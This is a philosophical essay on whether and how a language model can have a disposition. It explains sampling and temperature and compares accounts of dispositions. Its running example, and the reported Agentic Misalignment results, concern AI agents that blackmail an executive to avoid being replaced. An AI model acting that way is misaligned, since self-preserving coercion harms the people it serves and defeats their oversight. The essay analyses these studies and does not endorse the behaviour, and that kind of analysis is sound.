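# What it means for a language model to have a disposition

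## How a language model produces text, and what a disposition is

A disposition is a property that concerns what a thing does or would do in certain conditions. Fragility is the usual example, since a glass is fragile even if nothing ever hits it. People talk about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in much the same way, calling one model disposed to flatter its users and another disposed to refuse harmless requests. Some researchers try to measure such tendencies. *EigenBench* (2025), a method for comparing models' values, tests the hypothesis that models have "measurable dispositional tendencies that persist across prompts". The test combined five models with five opening instructions (a utilitarian outlook, a Taoist one, a neutral one and so on). The instruction accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the choice of model for the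 other 21%. The 21% is some evidence that something about a model carries over from prompt to prompt, but it doesn't establish what the word "disposition" refers to in a system whose output is partly random.

Suppose a company lets a language model manage a mailbox, and one of the emails is about a plan to replace the model with a newer one on Friday. An engineer runs the same prompt, meaning the instructions plus the contents of the mailbox, 100 times from scratch. In 88 runs, the model sorts the mail or asks a polite question about the handover. In the other 12, it writes to the manager in charge and threatens to reveal something embarrassing unless he cancels the replacement. It is hard to say from these results whether the model is disposed to threaten people.

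The numbers are made up, but the situation is close to real experiments. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of simulations from 2025, the AI company Anthropic gave 16 models the role of an email agent at a fictional firm. In the main blackmail test, the agent learns that a new system will replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The researchers deliberately removed the harmless alternatives and took 100 samples from each model. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of them, GPT-4o in 15% and Qwen3-235B in 9%. Most people would readily call Claude Opus 4 disposed to blackmail in that situation, but it is much less obvious whether to say the same of the other two.

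### From scores to text

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary size at roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all of them changes nothing.

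A formula known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, then

$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. At $T = 1$ the formula leaves the model's own probabilities as they are.

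Suppose the mailbox model has written "After Friday I will" and only three tokens could come next: "help" with a logit of 2, "stop" with 1 and "tell" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "help" to 0.87 and reduces "tell" to below 0.02, while raising it to 2 reduces "help" to 0.51 and raises "tell" to 0.19. Temperature changes how often the less probable tokens appear, though not the order of the probabilities, so a figure like 12 in 100 holds only for the temperature at which the engineer ran the test.

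Next, a procedure called the sampler picks a token at random. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at random at a line of length 1, cut into one piece per token, with the length of each piece equal to the token's probability. The token whose piece the dart hits becomes the next token of the text. The network then computes new logits for the longer text and the sampler picks again, repeating until it picks a special token that marks the end.

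Popular descriptions often leave out the random choice of each token. Even *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes generation as repeatedly appending "the most probable next tokens". That is accurate only for greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Under greedy decoding, the engineer's 100 runs would all produce the same email (small numerical differences in the hardware aside), so the puzzle about the 12 threats would not arise in this form. Aboulalaâ is right to resist the phrase "predict the next best word", because the network outputs the full set of probabilities, and choosing a word from it is a separate step.

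The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for a complete continuation made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

If a reply has three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, each given the text before it, the whole reply has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. The model's conditional distribution, $P(y \mid x)$, assigns a probability to every possible continuation $y$ of a text $x$. Sampling one token at a time at a temperature of 1 produces whole continuations with exactly the probabilities that $P(y \mid x)$ specifies.

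A threatening email is not a single $y$, however. There are countless ways to word a threat, and any particular email of 200 tokens has a minute probability. The probability that the model threatens at all is the sum over all of these wordings. If $A$ is the set of continuations that contain a threat, then

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_{y \in A} P(y \mid x)$$

The engineer's 12 runs out of 100 give an estimate of this sum. For simplicity, we assume its true value is 0.12.

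The softmax gives every token a positive probability in every context, because the exponential function never reaches zero. Every finite text therefore has a positive probability too, and in that sense any language model could answer any prompt with a threat. Many deployed samplers exclude the least probable tokens before drawing one, which rules out some texts. Even so, people must mean more than that a threat is possible when they call a model disposed to make one, since otherwise every model would be disposed to do everything.

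These probabilities come from training. Pre-training adjusts the network's parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token in a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. Post-training adjusts the parameters further, mostly on dialogues, so that the replies suit the developer's aims. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes post-training as refining one character among the many that the network can simulate.

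### Stimulus and manifestation

Philosophers usually describe a disposition by its stimulus, the condition that triggers it, and its manifestation, the response that displays it. For a fragile glass, the stimulus is being struck and the manifestation is breaking. The glass is fragile even while it sits untouched in a cupboard, because of something about its molecular structure. In the mailbox example, the stimulus is the prompt $x$, which includes the news of the replacement, and the manifestation is a continuation that contains a threat.

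David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) describes a thing as "disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s", and most later writers have adopted this form. It includes a time because a thing can gain or lose dispositions. In Lewis's own example, a glass-blower anneals a new joint to make it less fragile. Developers similarly change a language model's dispositions by training it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three blackmail-style tests. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists a similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Any claim about what "Claude Sonnet 4" is disposed to do therefore has to specify which version of the network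 it concerns.

The template is also more explicit than ordinary speech. Words like "fragile" and "soluble" name a disposition without stating its stimulus or its manifestation, and both can be hard to specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out that striking seems to be a stimulus for fragility, but it is unclear whether twisting and shaking are too. The manifestation need not be shattering either, since a fragile house of cards just collapses. The encyclopedia calls such everyday terms conventional dispositions and contrasts them with canonical ones, such as the disposition to break in response to being struck, which state both the stimulus and the manifestation. Lewis first translates the everyday term into one or more explicit descriptions, then asks what it takes for an explicit description to be true.

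The translation needs more care with language models than it usually gets. "Deceptive", "sycophantic" and "power-seeking" are everyday terms in this sense, and each could stand for a very large number of prompt-response pairs. Small changes to the prompt can also greatly change a model's behavior. In Anthropic's simulations, no model misbehaved in the control condition, where the agent faced neither replacement nor a conflict between its goal and the company's. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed anyone in response to the standard prompt, but did so in 12% of runs after the researchers made a small addition to it. The claim that Llama 4 Maverick is disposed to blackmail is therefore too vague to be true or false until someone specifies the prompt.

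Some philosophers doubt that the template fits every case. Hájek notes in *Minkish dispositions* that light rays are disposed to follow geodesics (the straightest available paths) without any stimulus. This worry hardly applies to language models, which always continue some text, so the explicit form suits them. The mailbox question becomes whether this version of the model is disposed to respond to $x$ with a threat.

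### The simple conditional analysis

The oldest precise account of dispositions is the simple conditional analysis, which says that a thing is disposed to give response $r$ to stimulus $s$ if and only if it would give $r$ if it underwent $s$. A glass is disposed to break when struck because it would break if someone struck it. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all held this view in the mid-twentieth century. Lewis rejected it because of cases in which the stimulus itself removes the disposition (finks), but he still thought it a decent rule of thumb, since most fragile things do break when struck.

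The mailbox model is a problem for the analysis even without such interference. The truth of "if the model were to receive $x$, it would write a threat" depends on how one understands "would".

On the most popular theory, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals, we consider the possible situations in which the "if" part holds and pick out those closest to the actual one. The sentence is true when the "then" part holds in all of them. Here the closest situations in which the model receives $x$ differ only in where the darts land. Those that end in a threat have about an eighth of the probability, and there is no obvious reason to count them as further away than the rest. So it is false that the model would threaten, because in some of the closest situations it doesn't, and false that it would refrain, because in others it does threaten. On this analysis,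 the model is therefore disposed to do neither.

Other theories of "would" give other results. Robert Stalnaker held that one of the two sentences, "it would threaten" or "it would not", must be true, but nothing about the model or the prompt determines which. For Hannes Leitgeb, a "would" sentence can be true if the chance of the outcome is high enough, so "it would not" might be true if 0.88 counts as high. Hájek requires a chance of 1, so both sentences are again false. On Alexander Kocurek's view, both could be unsettled.

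A defender of the analysis could reply that hardly any of these theories makes "it would threaten" true, so they mostly agree that the model is not disposed to threaten. But on the closest-situations theory and on Hájek's, the sentence is also false of a model that threatens in 96 runs out of 100, because the other 4 are enough to falsify it. It is just as false of a model that threatens once in a million runs. People who worry more about the first of these models than the second must therefore be responding to something other than whether the conditional is true.

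The simple conditional analysis has a further problem when the model actually receives the prompt. On most theories of conditionals, a conditional whose "if" part is true is itself true if the "then" part is also true, and false otherwise. Hájek uses this principle against the simple analysis with the example of a fragile glass that is struck but, by luck, doesn't break. The glass is fragile, yet "if it were struck, it would break" is false of it. By the same principle, the conditional in the engineer's test is true in the 12 runs that end in a threat and false in the other 88. The simple analysis therefore implies that the model has the disposition in some runs and lacks it in others, even though the parameters, the prompt and $P(y \mid x)$ are the same in every run.

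The trouble arises because the conditional allows only one response to a given stimulus, whereas $P(y \mid x)$ covers many, each with its own probability. There are three main ways to replace the conditional. The first is to identify the disposition with the model's most probable output, which would make the mailbox model disposed to behave well if outputs are counted by kind of behaviour. The second is to identify it with an average, which would give a rate, such as 0.12 for this prompt or another figure over a stated range of prompts. The third is to identify it with the whole conditional distribution, in which case the 12 threats and the 88 harmless replies would all display the same disposition.

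## Dispositions that show themselves only some of the time

A fragile glass can survive a blow by luck. Hájek thinks most dispositions are like this. He calls a disposition "minkish" if a thing has it but might not display it in response to the stimulus. If the mailbox model is disposed to threaten people at all, that disposition is minkish, because the model makes threats in only 12% of runs. Accounts of dispositions treat such cases very differently, and some imply that a system whose response depends on chance can't have the disposition, however often it responds that way.

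### The 90% glass

Hájek's argument concerns a glass that has a 90% chance of breaking if someone strikes it. In steps, it goes like this:

1. The glass is fragile, and it is disposed to break when struck.
2. If someone struck it, there would be a 10% chance of its surviving, so it might not break.
3. If it might not break, then it is false that it would break.
4. So it is false that the glass would break if someone struck it.

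On the simple conditional analysis, 1 and 4 cannot both be true, so Hájek concludes that the analysis is wrong.

Step 3 is the one philosophers dispute. Lewis once suggested that "it might not break" can be read as saying only that survival would be possible, which is compatible with the glass's breaking. Hájek replies that this reading doesn't explain why "it would break, but it might not" sounds so much like a contradiction. Stalnaker's followers could also resist the step, but Hájek doesn't depend on it alone, since he can appeal to the struck glass that survives by luck. Calling the conditional indeterminate doesn't help either, because it is plainly true that the glass is fragile.

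For language models, step 1 matters more. Hardly anyone would deny that a glass with a 90% chance of breaking has a disposition to break, but people disagree about whether a 12% chance is enough. The argument shows that a thing can have a disposition without being certain to display it, but not how low the chance can be.

### Chancy responses and unspecific stimuli

A fragile glass can also survive being struck because of where the blow lands, rather than by chance. Suppose a tenth of its surface is so strong that a blow there never breaks it, while a blow anywhere else always does. "If someone struck it, it would break" is false of this glass as well, because "struck" covers blows with different results, and the blow might land on the strong part.

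Hájek points out that a disposition can fail to show itself because of chance or because of the circumstances, and that neither reduces to the other. A glass can have the same 90% chance of breaking wherever it is struck. It can also have one strong spot, so that it always breaks unless the blow lands there. The two can combine, as when a glass has a spot where a blow will probably not break it.

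Both sources are present in language models. When the engineer runs one mailbox prompt 100 times, the stimulus is identical each time, so only chance separates the 12 threats from the 88 harmless replies. But a claim that the model is disposed to threaten people when it learns that it will be replaced covers an enormous number of prompts. The replacement could be due on Friday or next spring, and the manager could be rude or apologetic. Some of these prompts may not produce threats, just as the glass may not break when struck on its strong spot. In a real case, Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed only after a small addition to the prompt. Greedy decoding would remove the chance but leave the variation between prompts.

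Changing "would break" to "would probably break" repairs the simple analysis for the glass with a uniform 90% chance of breaking, but not for the glass with the strong spot. The second glass's chance of breaking is close to 0 for some blows and close to 1 for the rest. It is false that the chance would be high if someone struck this glass, because the blow might land on the strong spot. One can get 90% by averaging over the whole surface, but only by assuming that every part is equally likely to be struck, and nothing about the glass itself supports that assumption.

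Hájek also mentions a worry about circularity, since some philosophers understand objective chances as graded dispositions. This is less pressing for a language model, because the softmax gives the probability without mentioning dispositions. The strong-spot objection also no longer applies once the claim is about a single, fully specified prompt. It is true that if the model received $x$, the chance of a threat would be 0.12. However, "would probably threaten" is still false, so the repaired analysis sets the threshold at one half without any argument for that threshold.

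### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis's own repair relies on the causal basis of a disposition, the underlying property that produces the manifestation. In simplified form, a thing is disposed to give response $r$ to stimulus $s$ if and only if it has some intrinsic property $B$ such that, if it underwent $s$ and kept $B$ for long enough, $s$ and $B$ would together cause it to give $r$. Lewis designed this for cases such as a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass and will toughen it the moment anyone strikes it. If struck, the glass wouldn't break, but it would if it kept its molecular structure, so it still counts as disposed to break.

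The repair doesn't solve the problem of chance, because nothing can cause a breaking that doesn't happen. If a glass that had a 90% chance of breaking survives a blow, its structure and the blow have not jointly caused it to break, even though it was fragile and kept its structure throughout. The mailbox model's parameters are a natural candidate for $B$. They are the same in all 100 runs, but in 88 of those runs the model makes no threat, so the parameters don't cause one.

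Hájek notes that Lewis would have trouble rejecting this, because Lewis took the world to be chancy and called counterfactuals that specify one outcome of a chancy process "flatly, determinately false". Schlosser's *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* states the reformed analysis without the word "cause". In this version, to have a disposition is to have an intrinsic property in virtue of which the thing would give the response if it received the stimulus and kept the property. But this version still contains "would", so the 88 harmless runs are a problem for it too.

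One could weaken the effect, so that $s$ and $B$ would cause the thing to have a certain chance of giving $r$. That is true of the mailbox model in every run. In *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* (2011), Barbara Vetter objects that a similar proposal by other philosophers seems to describe a disposition to have a high chance of breaking, when the aim was to describe a disposition to break.

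### Choi's defence of the simple analysis

Sungho Choi defends the simple conditional analysis by being stricter about which dispositions things have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denies that a fragile glass in protective packing is disposed to break when struck. In his view, it is disposed to break when struck without the packing, as the conditional analysis predicts. Hájek takes a similar view of the sorcerer's glass. He holds that it is fragile in the everyday sense but not disposed to break when struck, because it would turn into a sturdy glass first.

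Choi and Hájek disagree about chance. Choi counts it in favor of the simple analysis that a thing disposed to break when struck must break whenever it is struck. Hájek objects that a glass could shatter with probability 1 when struck and still not be guaranteed to shatter. (An event with probability 0 can still happen. A fair coin tossed infinitely often could land heads every time, for example.) He also describes a glass that shatters unless the blow lands on one exact point. Choi's view implies that neither glass is disposed to break when struck. Quantum mechanics arguably leaves a tiny chance of a freak outcome almost everywhere, so on this view hardly anything would have the dispositions that people ascribe to it.

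Choi's view has even stranger results for language models. Every text has some probability, so no prompt guarantees any particular kind of behaviour, and not even Claude Opus 4 would be disposed to blackmail. Choi could reply, as he does about the packing, that the model is disposed to blackmail in response to the prompt together with a particular series of dart throws. But the same would be true of every other model, because each has some series of throws that leads to blackmail.

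### The proportion account

In *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), David Manley and Ryan Wasserman raise five objections to conditional analyses of dispositions, besides the familiar ones from finks and masks. One is that dispositions come in degrees, since one glass can be more fragile than another, while conditionals are only true or false. Another uses a sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel. The block breaks only if it lands on one particular corner, at just the right angle and with just the right force. It is true that the block would break if dropped in exactly that way, but nobody would call the block fragile.

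They propose the proportion account, on which a thing is disposed to M in C if and only if it would M in some suitable proportion of C-cases. A C-case is one specific way for the stimulus to occur, such as a fall from exactly one metre onto a surface of a stated hardness. The concrete block would break in very few of its possible falls, while a delicate glass with a small strong spot would break in nearly all of them. One thing is more disposed to M than another if it would M in a larger proportion of the cases.

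Manley and Wasserman replaced "most" with "a suitable proportion" in their account because some dispositions show themselves in only a minority of cases. A man may be disposed to become violent in the evening even if he does so on only a third of evenings, and an illness may be disposed to spread on contact even if most contacts don't spread it.

Chance is a problem even for this account. Vetter imagines an object with a 99% chance of breaking in every case in which it falls. It always has a 1% chance of surviving, so "it would break" is false in each case. The proportion of cases in which it would break is therefore zero, and the object doesn't count as fragile. Manley and Wasserman suggest using "would probably" if the laws of nature involve chance, but admit that this isn't enough to measure degrees of fragility. Vetter points out that it also requires two thresholds, one for the chance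 of breaking within each case and another for the proportion of cases. She prefers to make the cases so specific that each includes the outcome of the chance process. The object then breaks in about 99% of cases, and a single threshold is enough.

The choice makes a large difference to the mailbox model. If the prompt $x$ is a single case, "it would threaten" is false in that case, so the proportion is 0. Changing "would" to "would probably" still gives 0, even for a model that threatened in 49% of runs. In Vetter's version, each case consists of the prompt plus a complete series of dart throws, and threats make up 12% of the cases, which matches what the engineer observed.

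It isn't obvious, though, what a proportion of infinitely many cases is. The points between 1 and 2 metres on a ruler can be paired one to one with the points between 2 and 100, yet the second stretch is clearly bigger. We can compare the stretches by length, but comparing sets of ways to drop a glass would require some other measure. Manley and Wasserman consider two candidates, objective probability and a measure that physicists use for the possible states of a system, but they have doubts about both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that ordinary speakers would need some access to this measure, since they use words like "fragile" without difficulty.

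For a single prompt, the model's conditional distribution $P(y \mid x)$ solves this problem exactly. It assigns probabilities to continuations, and the 12% is the share that goes to threats. There is no comparable distribution over the prompts that people mean by "news of a replacement". Weighting every possible string of tokens equally would fill the sample with gibberish. Whoever makes the claim has to choose a range of prompts and how to weight them.

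### Vetter's possibility account

In a later paper, *Dispositions without Conditionals* (2014), Vetter drops the stimulus and identifies a disposition by its manifestation alone. On her account, to have a disposition is for its manifestation to be possible in some sense. A fragile vase, for example, is one that can easily break. She notes that dictionaries define such words this way, without an "if". They define "soluble", for instance, as capable of being dissolved.

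We can measure how easily a thing breaks by holding its internal make-up fixed, varying its surroundings as much as possible, and finding the proportion of situations in which it breaks. A fragile thing doesn't have to break in a large proportion of them, since even a champagne glass stands safely on a shelf in most possible situations. Vetter describes the amount required as "a few". The word "breakable" requires less, so a steel bridge that collapses once was breakable but not necessarily fragile.

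Vetter's account replaces infinite sets of cases with a finite sample that is as varied as possible, so it doesn't need a measure on infinite sets. In her example, Ann gets angry whenever someone shouts at her but never otherwise. Betty sometimes gets angry when people shout at her, stare at her or tell her to wait, and sometimes because she didn't get the dessert she wanted. Even if both get angry equally often, Vetter would call Betty more irascible, partly because other people can't avoid her anger so easily. A tester could likewise choose a varied set of prompts instead of many versions of the same one.

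Manley and Wasserman object that possibility is too weak. An atom may remain stable in many possible situations and still not count as disposed to remain stable. Vetter replies that stability is the absence of a disposition to change. If changing in a few possible situations is enough to make an atom unstable, a stable atom must change in hardly any. This seems a fair answer for stability, but van Rooij and Schulz (2019) raise an objection that is harder to meet in *Natural kinds and dispositions*. They argue that nearly every substance would be soluble on her account, because nearly everything dissolves in sufficiently hot liquid metal. She could exclude such extreme situations as irrelevant, but they think her account would then be much less specific than it first appears.

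Theorists also disagree about grammar. Gasparri (2021), in *Proportional dispositional predicates*, notes that many theorists dislike Vetter's "few" because it requires a mysterious quantity between "some" and "all". Simona Aimar instead makes ease part of the manifestation, so that a fragile thing is one that possibly breaks-easily. Gasparri thinks this cannot entirely replace proportions and combines the two ideas.

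The possibility account is difficult to apply to language models. Nearly every model can produce nearly every text, so the account depends entirely on what counts as doing so "easily". It also leaves out the stimulus, which changes how often the disposition shows itself. Vetter suggests in her earlier paper that a typical fragile thing might break in at least 70% of the cases in which someone drops it, but in less than 1% of all situations. Similarly, the mailbox model may threaten people in 12% of runs with the replacement prompt, but in a minute fraction of all its outputs. Someone who wants to keep the 12% figure has to include the news of the replacement in the manifestation, just as Vetter treats claustrophobia as the possibility that enclosed rooms cause anxiety.

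Vetter also looked at the phrase "disposed to" in a corpus of 425 million words of American English and found no example that ascribed a lasting tendency to an inanimate object. The subjects were almost always agents, and "willing to" was often the best paraphrase. A reader told that a language model is disposed to threaten people may therefore think the model is willing to threaten them, which a rate of 12% cannot establish.

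### Habits and comparisons

Michael Fara starts from exceptions that people accept in everyday speech. In *Dispositions and habituals* (2005), he observes that wood is disposed to burn when heated but doesn't burn in a vacuum chamber. On his account, which he also defends in his dissertation, *Dispositions and Their Ascriptions*, a thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it has some intrinsic property in virtue of which it Ms when C. The clause "it Ms when C" is a habitual sentence, like "John smokes when he is nervous", which can be true even if John is sometimes nervous and doesn't smoke. Habitual sentences belong to a wider class called generics, which also includes "birds fly".

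This explains why a few exceptions don't matter, but not how many are too many. "The model threatens people when it learns that it will be replaced" sounds true if the model does so 96% of the time and false if it does so one time in a million. At 12%, English speakers could reasonably disagree. Van Rooij and Schulz likewise complain that Fara gives no specific theory of generics, and they offer one based on comparison.

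They point out that "lions have manes" is true although fewer than half of lions have one, because other animals hardly ever do. On their first proposal, a thing of kind $k$ is disposed to $m$ in condition $C$ if the following difference is well above zero:

$$\Delta P = P(m \mid k, C) - P(m \mid \text{other kinds}, C)$$

All copies of a language model version have the same parameters, so a version is a reasonable equivalent of a kind. If the mailbox model threatens in 12% of runs and other models in 1%, the difference is 0.11. On Anthropic's blackmail test, the difference for GPT-4o (15%) is 0.06 when compared with Qwen3-235B (9%), but −0.81 when compared with Claude Opus 4 (96%). Whether GPT-4o counts as disposed to blackmail therefore depends heavily on which models it is compared with.

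If every model resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, the difference would be zero, and none would count as disposed to blackmail. Van Rooij and Schulz improve the measure slightly by dividing the difference by $1 - P(m \mid \text{other kinds}, C)$. A kind that always shows the behaviour gets the maximum score of 1, even if other kinds show it 90% of the time. But the models that all blackmail in 96% of runs would still score zero, so one would have to compare them with something else, such as older models or human secretaries.

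Van Rooij and Schulz also add a causal condition, because a pattern can be an accident. If a sorcerer makes John smoke whenever John is nervous, John isn't disposed to smoke when nervous, even though he does. In the final version of their account, the kind must have a relatively high causal power to produce the behaviour, meaning that things outside the kind that don't show the behaviour would often show it if they belonged to the kind. This is hard to test with lions, but an engineer can swap one language model for another and keep the prompt and sampler settings the same.

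### Rattlesnakes, uranium and the 12% model

Hájek gives two examples of dispositions with low chances. It can be true that rattlesnakes are disposed to attack when provoked even if they do so less than half the time, especially when they are contrasted with more docile snakes. His other example, which he admits is more contestable, is a uranium-238 atom. It seems disposed to decay at every moment, although its chance of decaying at any exact moment is 0. The table applies the accounts to these examples and to the mailbox model, assuming for illustration that a rattlesnake attacks in 40% of cases.

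| Account | Rattlesnake, 40% | Uranium at one moment, 0 | Mailbox model, 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple conditional analysis | No | No | No |
| "Would probably" | No | No | No |
| Lewis's reformed analysis | No | No | No |
| Proportion account, with Vetter's specific cases | Yes, if 40% is suitable | No | Yes, if 12% is suitable |
| Vetter's possibility account | Yes, if it can easily attack | Yes, if bare possibility is enough | Yes, if it can easily threaten |
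| Fara's habitual account | Yes, if "it attacks when provoked" is true | Doubtful | Unclear |
| van Rooij and Schulz's comparison | Yes, if other snakes attack much less | No, the same as gold | Yes, if other models threaten much less |

The accounts that yield three negative answers do so whenever the chance is below one half, and the simple and reformed analyses do so even when it is 90%. This is a good reason to reject these accounts for language models.

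The uranium problem largely goes away over a longer period. About half of all uranium-238 atoms decay within 4.5 billion years, while ordinary gold atoms don't decay at all, so both the proportion account and the comparison give the expected answer. The size of the stimulus matters for the mailbox model too. If it receives the replacement prompt in six independent runs, the chance of at least one threat is $1 - 0.88^6$, or about 54%. In 20 runs it is 92%. Someone who requires a majority would have to say that the same model isn't disposed to threaten when it receives the prompt once, but is disposed to threaten at least once when it receives the prompt six times, and these statements are consistent.

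Every account that can accommodate the 12% model needs a threshold, but none gives a number. Vetter asks what Manley and Wasserman's "suitable proportion" is supposed to be suitable for. The answer depends partly on the disposition word and partly on the context. A thing is breakable if it breaks in even one case, fragile if it breaks in a few, and robust if it stays intact in most. More things count as fragile in aeronautics than in a kitchen, presumably because breakages there have worse consequences. A company that plans to run the mailbox model on 10,000 such mailboxes should expect about 1,200 threats, so it has good reason to set the threshold well below 12%. A researcher who wants to know what is distinctive about the model may care more about how it compares with other models.

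This doesn't make the disposition a matter of opinion. Whether someone counts as tall also depends on context, but their height doesn't. Two people who accept the figure of 0.12 for the same prompt can still disagree about whether the model is disposed to threaten people, because they have different thresholds or comparisons in mind. They should agree on the threshold before the test so that they don't fit it to the result.

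With a threshold of 10%, the mailbox model is disposed both to threaten people and to behave well. These dispositions are compatible on Hájek's account, which allows the uranium atom a weak disposition to decay and a strong disposition not to. The mailbox model can likewise have a weak disposition to threaten people, which it does 12% of the time, and a strong disposition to sort the mail or ask about the handover, which it does the other 88% of the time.

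## Whether the weights, the sampler or the deployed system has the disposition

The 12% in the mailbox test depended on the company's instructions at the top of the prompt, the logits the network computed, and the temperature the engineer chose for the sampler, which turned those logits into text. If 12% measures a disposition, the disposition could belong to the network's parameters (its weights) or to the whole deployed system. The sampler alone is a poor candidate, because it selects text according to the probabilities it receives, whether that text is a threat or a recipe.

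### Where the model ends

The most explicit proposal comes from two philosophers, Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*. Their topic is what models can do, but they first have to settle what a model is. They identify it by its architecture and parameters and ignore the hardware, since people talk about what GPT-4 can do and hardly ever about what it can do on particular chips. The model is then a function that takes a list of tokens and returns a logit for every token in the vocabulary $V$:

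$$p_\theta : (x_1, \dots, x_n) \mapsto z \in \mathbb{R}^{|V|}$$

Everything else counts as a background condition, including the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), the temperature, the sampler and its random seed, any content filters, and the system prompt (the text a developer inserts before the user's first message). Harding and Sharadin compare these to the lighting in a room where a man tries to tell Ming vases from forgeries, a skill he keeps even when the light is dim.

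Their main reason is that evaluators vary these things but still think they are testing the same model. Some evaluators leave out the sampler. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a test in which models chose between two options labelled 1 and 2, so a single token gave the whole answer. The researchers took the probabilities of the two tokens from the network's output before any sampling. With human subjects, they would have had to estimate such probabilities from repeated trials. The mailbox engineer can't use this method, because a threat can be worded in many ways and no single token determines whether an email contains one.

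The function $p_\theta$ returns scores, which become probabilities only once someone picks a temperature. Taking probabilities "directly" from the network normally means using a temperature of 1. That is a sensible default, since pre-training fits the probabilities at that setting, but it is still a choice. If the model is just $p_\theta$, then at most it is disposed to threaten people 12% of the time at a certain temperature, with a certain sampler and prompt.

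### The fixed point rule

Harding and Sharadin call their boundary "largely conventional". Their rule for drawing one, which they call the fixed point perspective, is that it makes sense to treat a feature of the set-up as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same across all evaluations of the model.

Suppose the company sells the mailbox agent as an app with the temperature fixed at 1. A consumer group that tests the agent through the app can't vary the temperature, the system prompt or the filters, so by the rule all three look like part of the model. But the company's engineers test the same network at 0, 0.5 and 1, so for them the temperature is a background condition.

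The rule seems to favour the engineers because it mentions *all* evaluations. A single test at another temperature, run anywhere, would be enough to exclude the temperature from the model. But until the engineers ran that test, the temperature would have been part of the model. It would be strange if a private experiment could change what the model is while the app and the network stay the same.

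Harding and Sharadin offer a convention and judge it by its usefulness for evaluation, so this objection is less serious for them than it would be for a theory of what models really are. On that reading, the consumer group and the engineers can each draw their own boundary, as long as they say where it is. If they don't, they may seem to contradict each other. Suppose a filter in the app catches three quarters of the threats. The group tests the app and reports that the model threatens people in 3% of runs, while the engineers test the model without the filter and report 12%, and both are right about the system they tested.

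Harding and Sharadin think that sufficiently complex scaffolding, such as a program that chains together many calls to a network, amounts to a new model. Under the rule, a mailbox agent built that way could have dispositions that nobody would find by testing the network on its own.

### Turning up the temperature

In the three-token example, the network has written "After Friday I will", and the logits for the next token are 2 for "help", 1 for "stop" and 0 for "tell".

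| Temperature | "help" | "stop" | "tell" | "help" is more probable than "tell" by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 54.6 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 7.4 |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 2.7 |

If the operator raises the temperature from 0.5 to 2, "tell" becomes nearly twelve times as probable, and customers would see it about 186 times in 1,000 uses instead of 16. They could naturally say that the product has become more disposed to tell.

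The weights and the logits, however, are the same at every temperature. The factor in the last column is always $e^{2/T}$, where 2 is the gap between the highest logit and the lowest. So one could say that the weights have a single disposition, which shows itself at different rates at different temperatures. Philosophers call a disposition multi-track if it has more than one pair of stimulus and manifestation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an electron, which experiences different forces at different distances from a charge. The electron's own charge doesn't change with distance.

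Higher temperatures also spread out the choices of real models. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports tests of models' preferences among travel destinations at temperatures from 0.1 to 1. In all six settings, higher temperatures increased the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, and reduced the share going to the five most popular destinations. In the three-token example, the entropy rises from 0.64 bits at a temperature of 0.5 to 1.47 bits at 2, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three options.

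As the temperature rises without limit, each of the three tokens approaches a probability of one third, whatever its logit, so the weights have less and less effect on the system's output. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token with equal probability, and they think very few claims about abilities are true of it. Any network behaves like UNIFORM at a high enough temperature. If only whole systems had dispositions, systems built on a trained network and an untrained one would have the same dispositions at that temperature.

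Greedy decoding is the other extreme. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) describes a language model asked to toss a coin. It gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49, so its weights come close to simulating a fair coin. With a greedy sampler, the same weights would produce "Heads" every time.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic dispositions

A property is intrinsic to a thing if it depends only on what the thing itself is like. A person's shape is intrinsic, but being somebody's brother is not, because it depends on someone else. Lewis assumes in *Finkish Dispositions* that dispositions are intrinsic, so two exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. He therefore thinks the glass under the sorcerer's protection is still disposed to break when struck, because it is an exact duplicate of unprotected glasses from the same production line, which are disposed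 to break.

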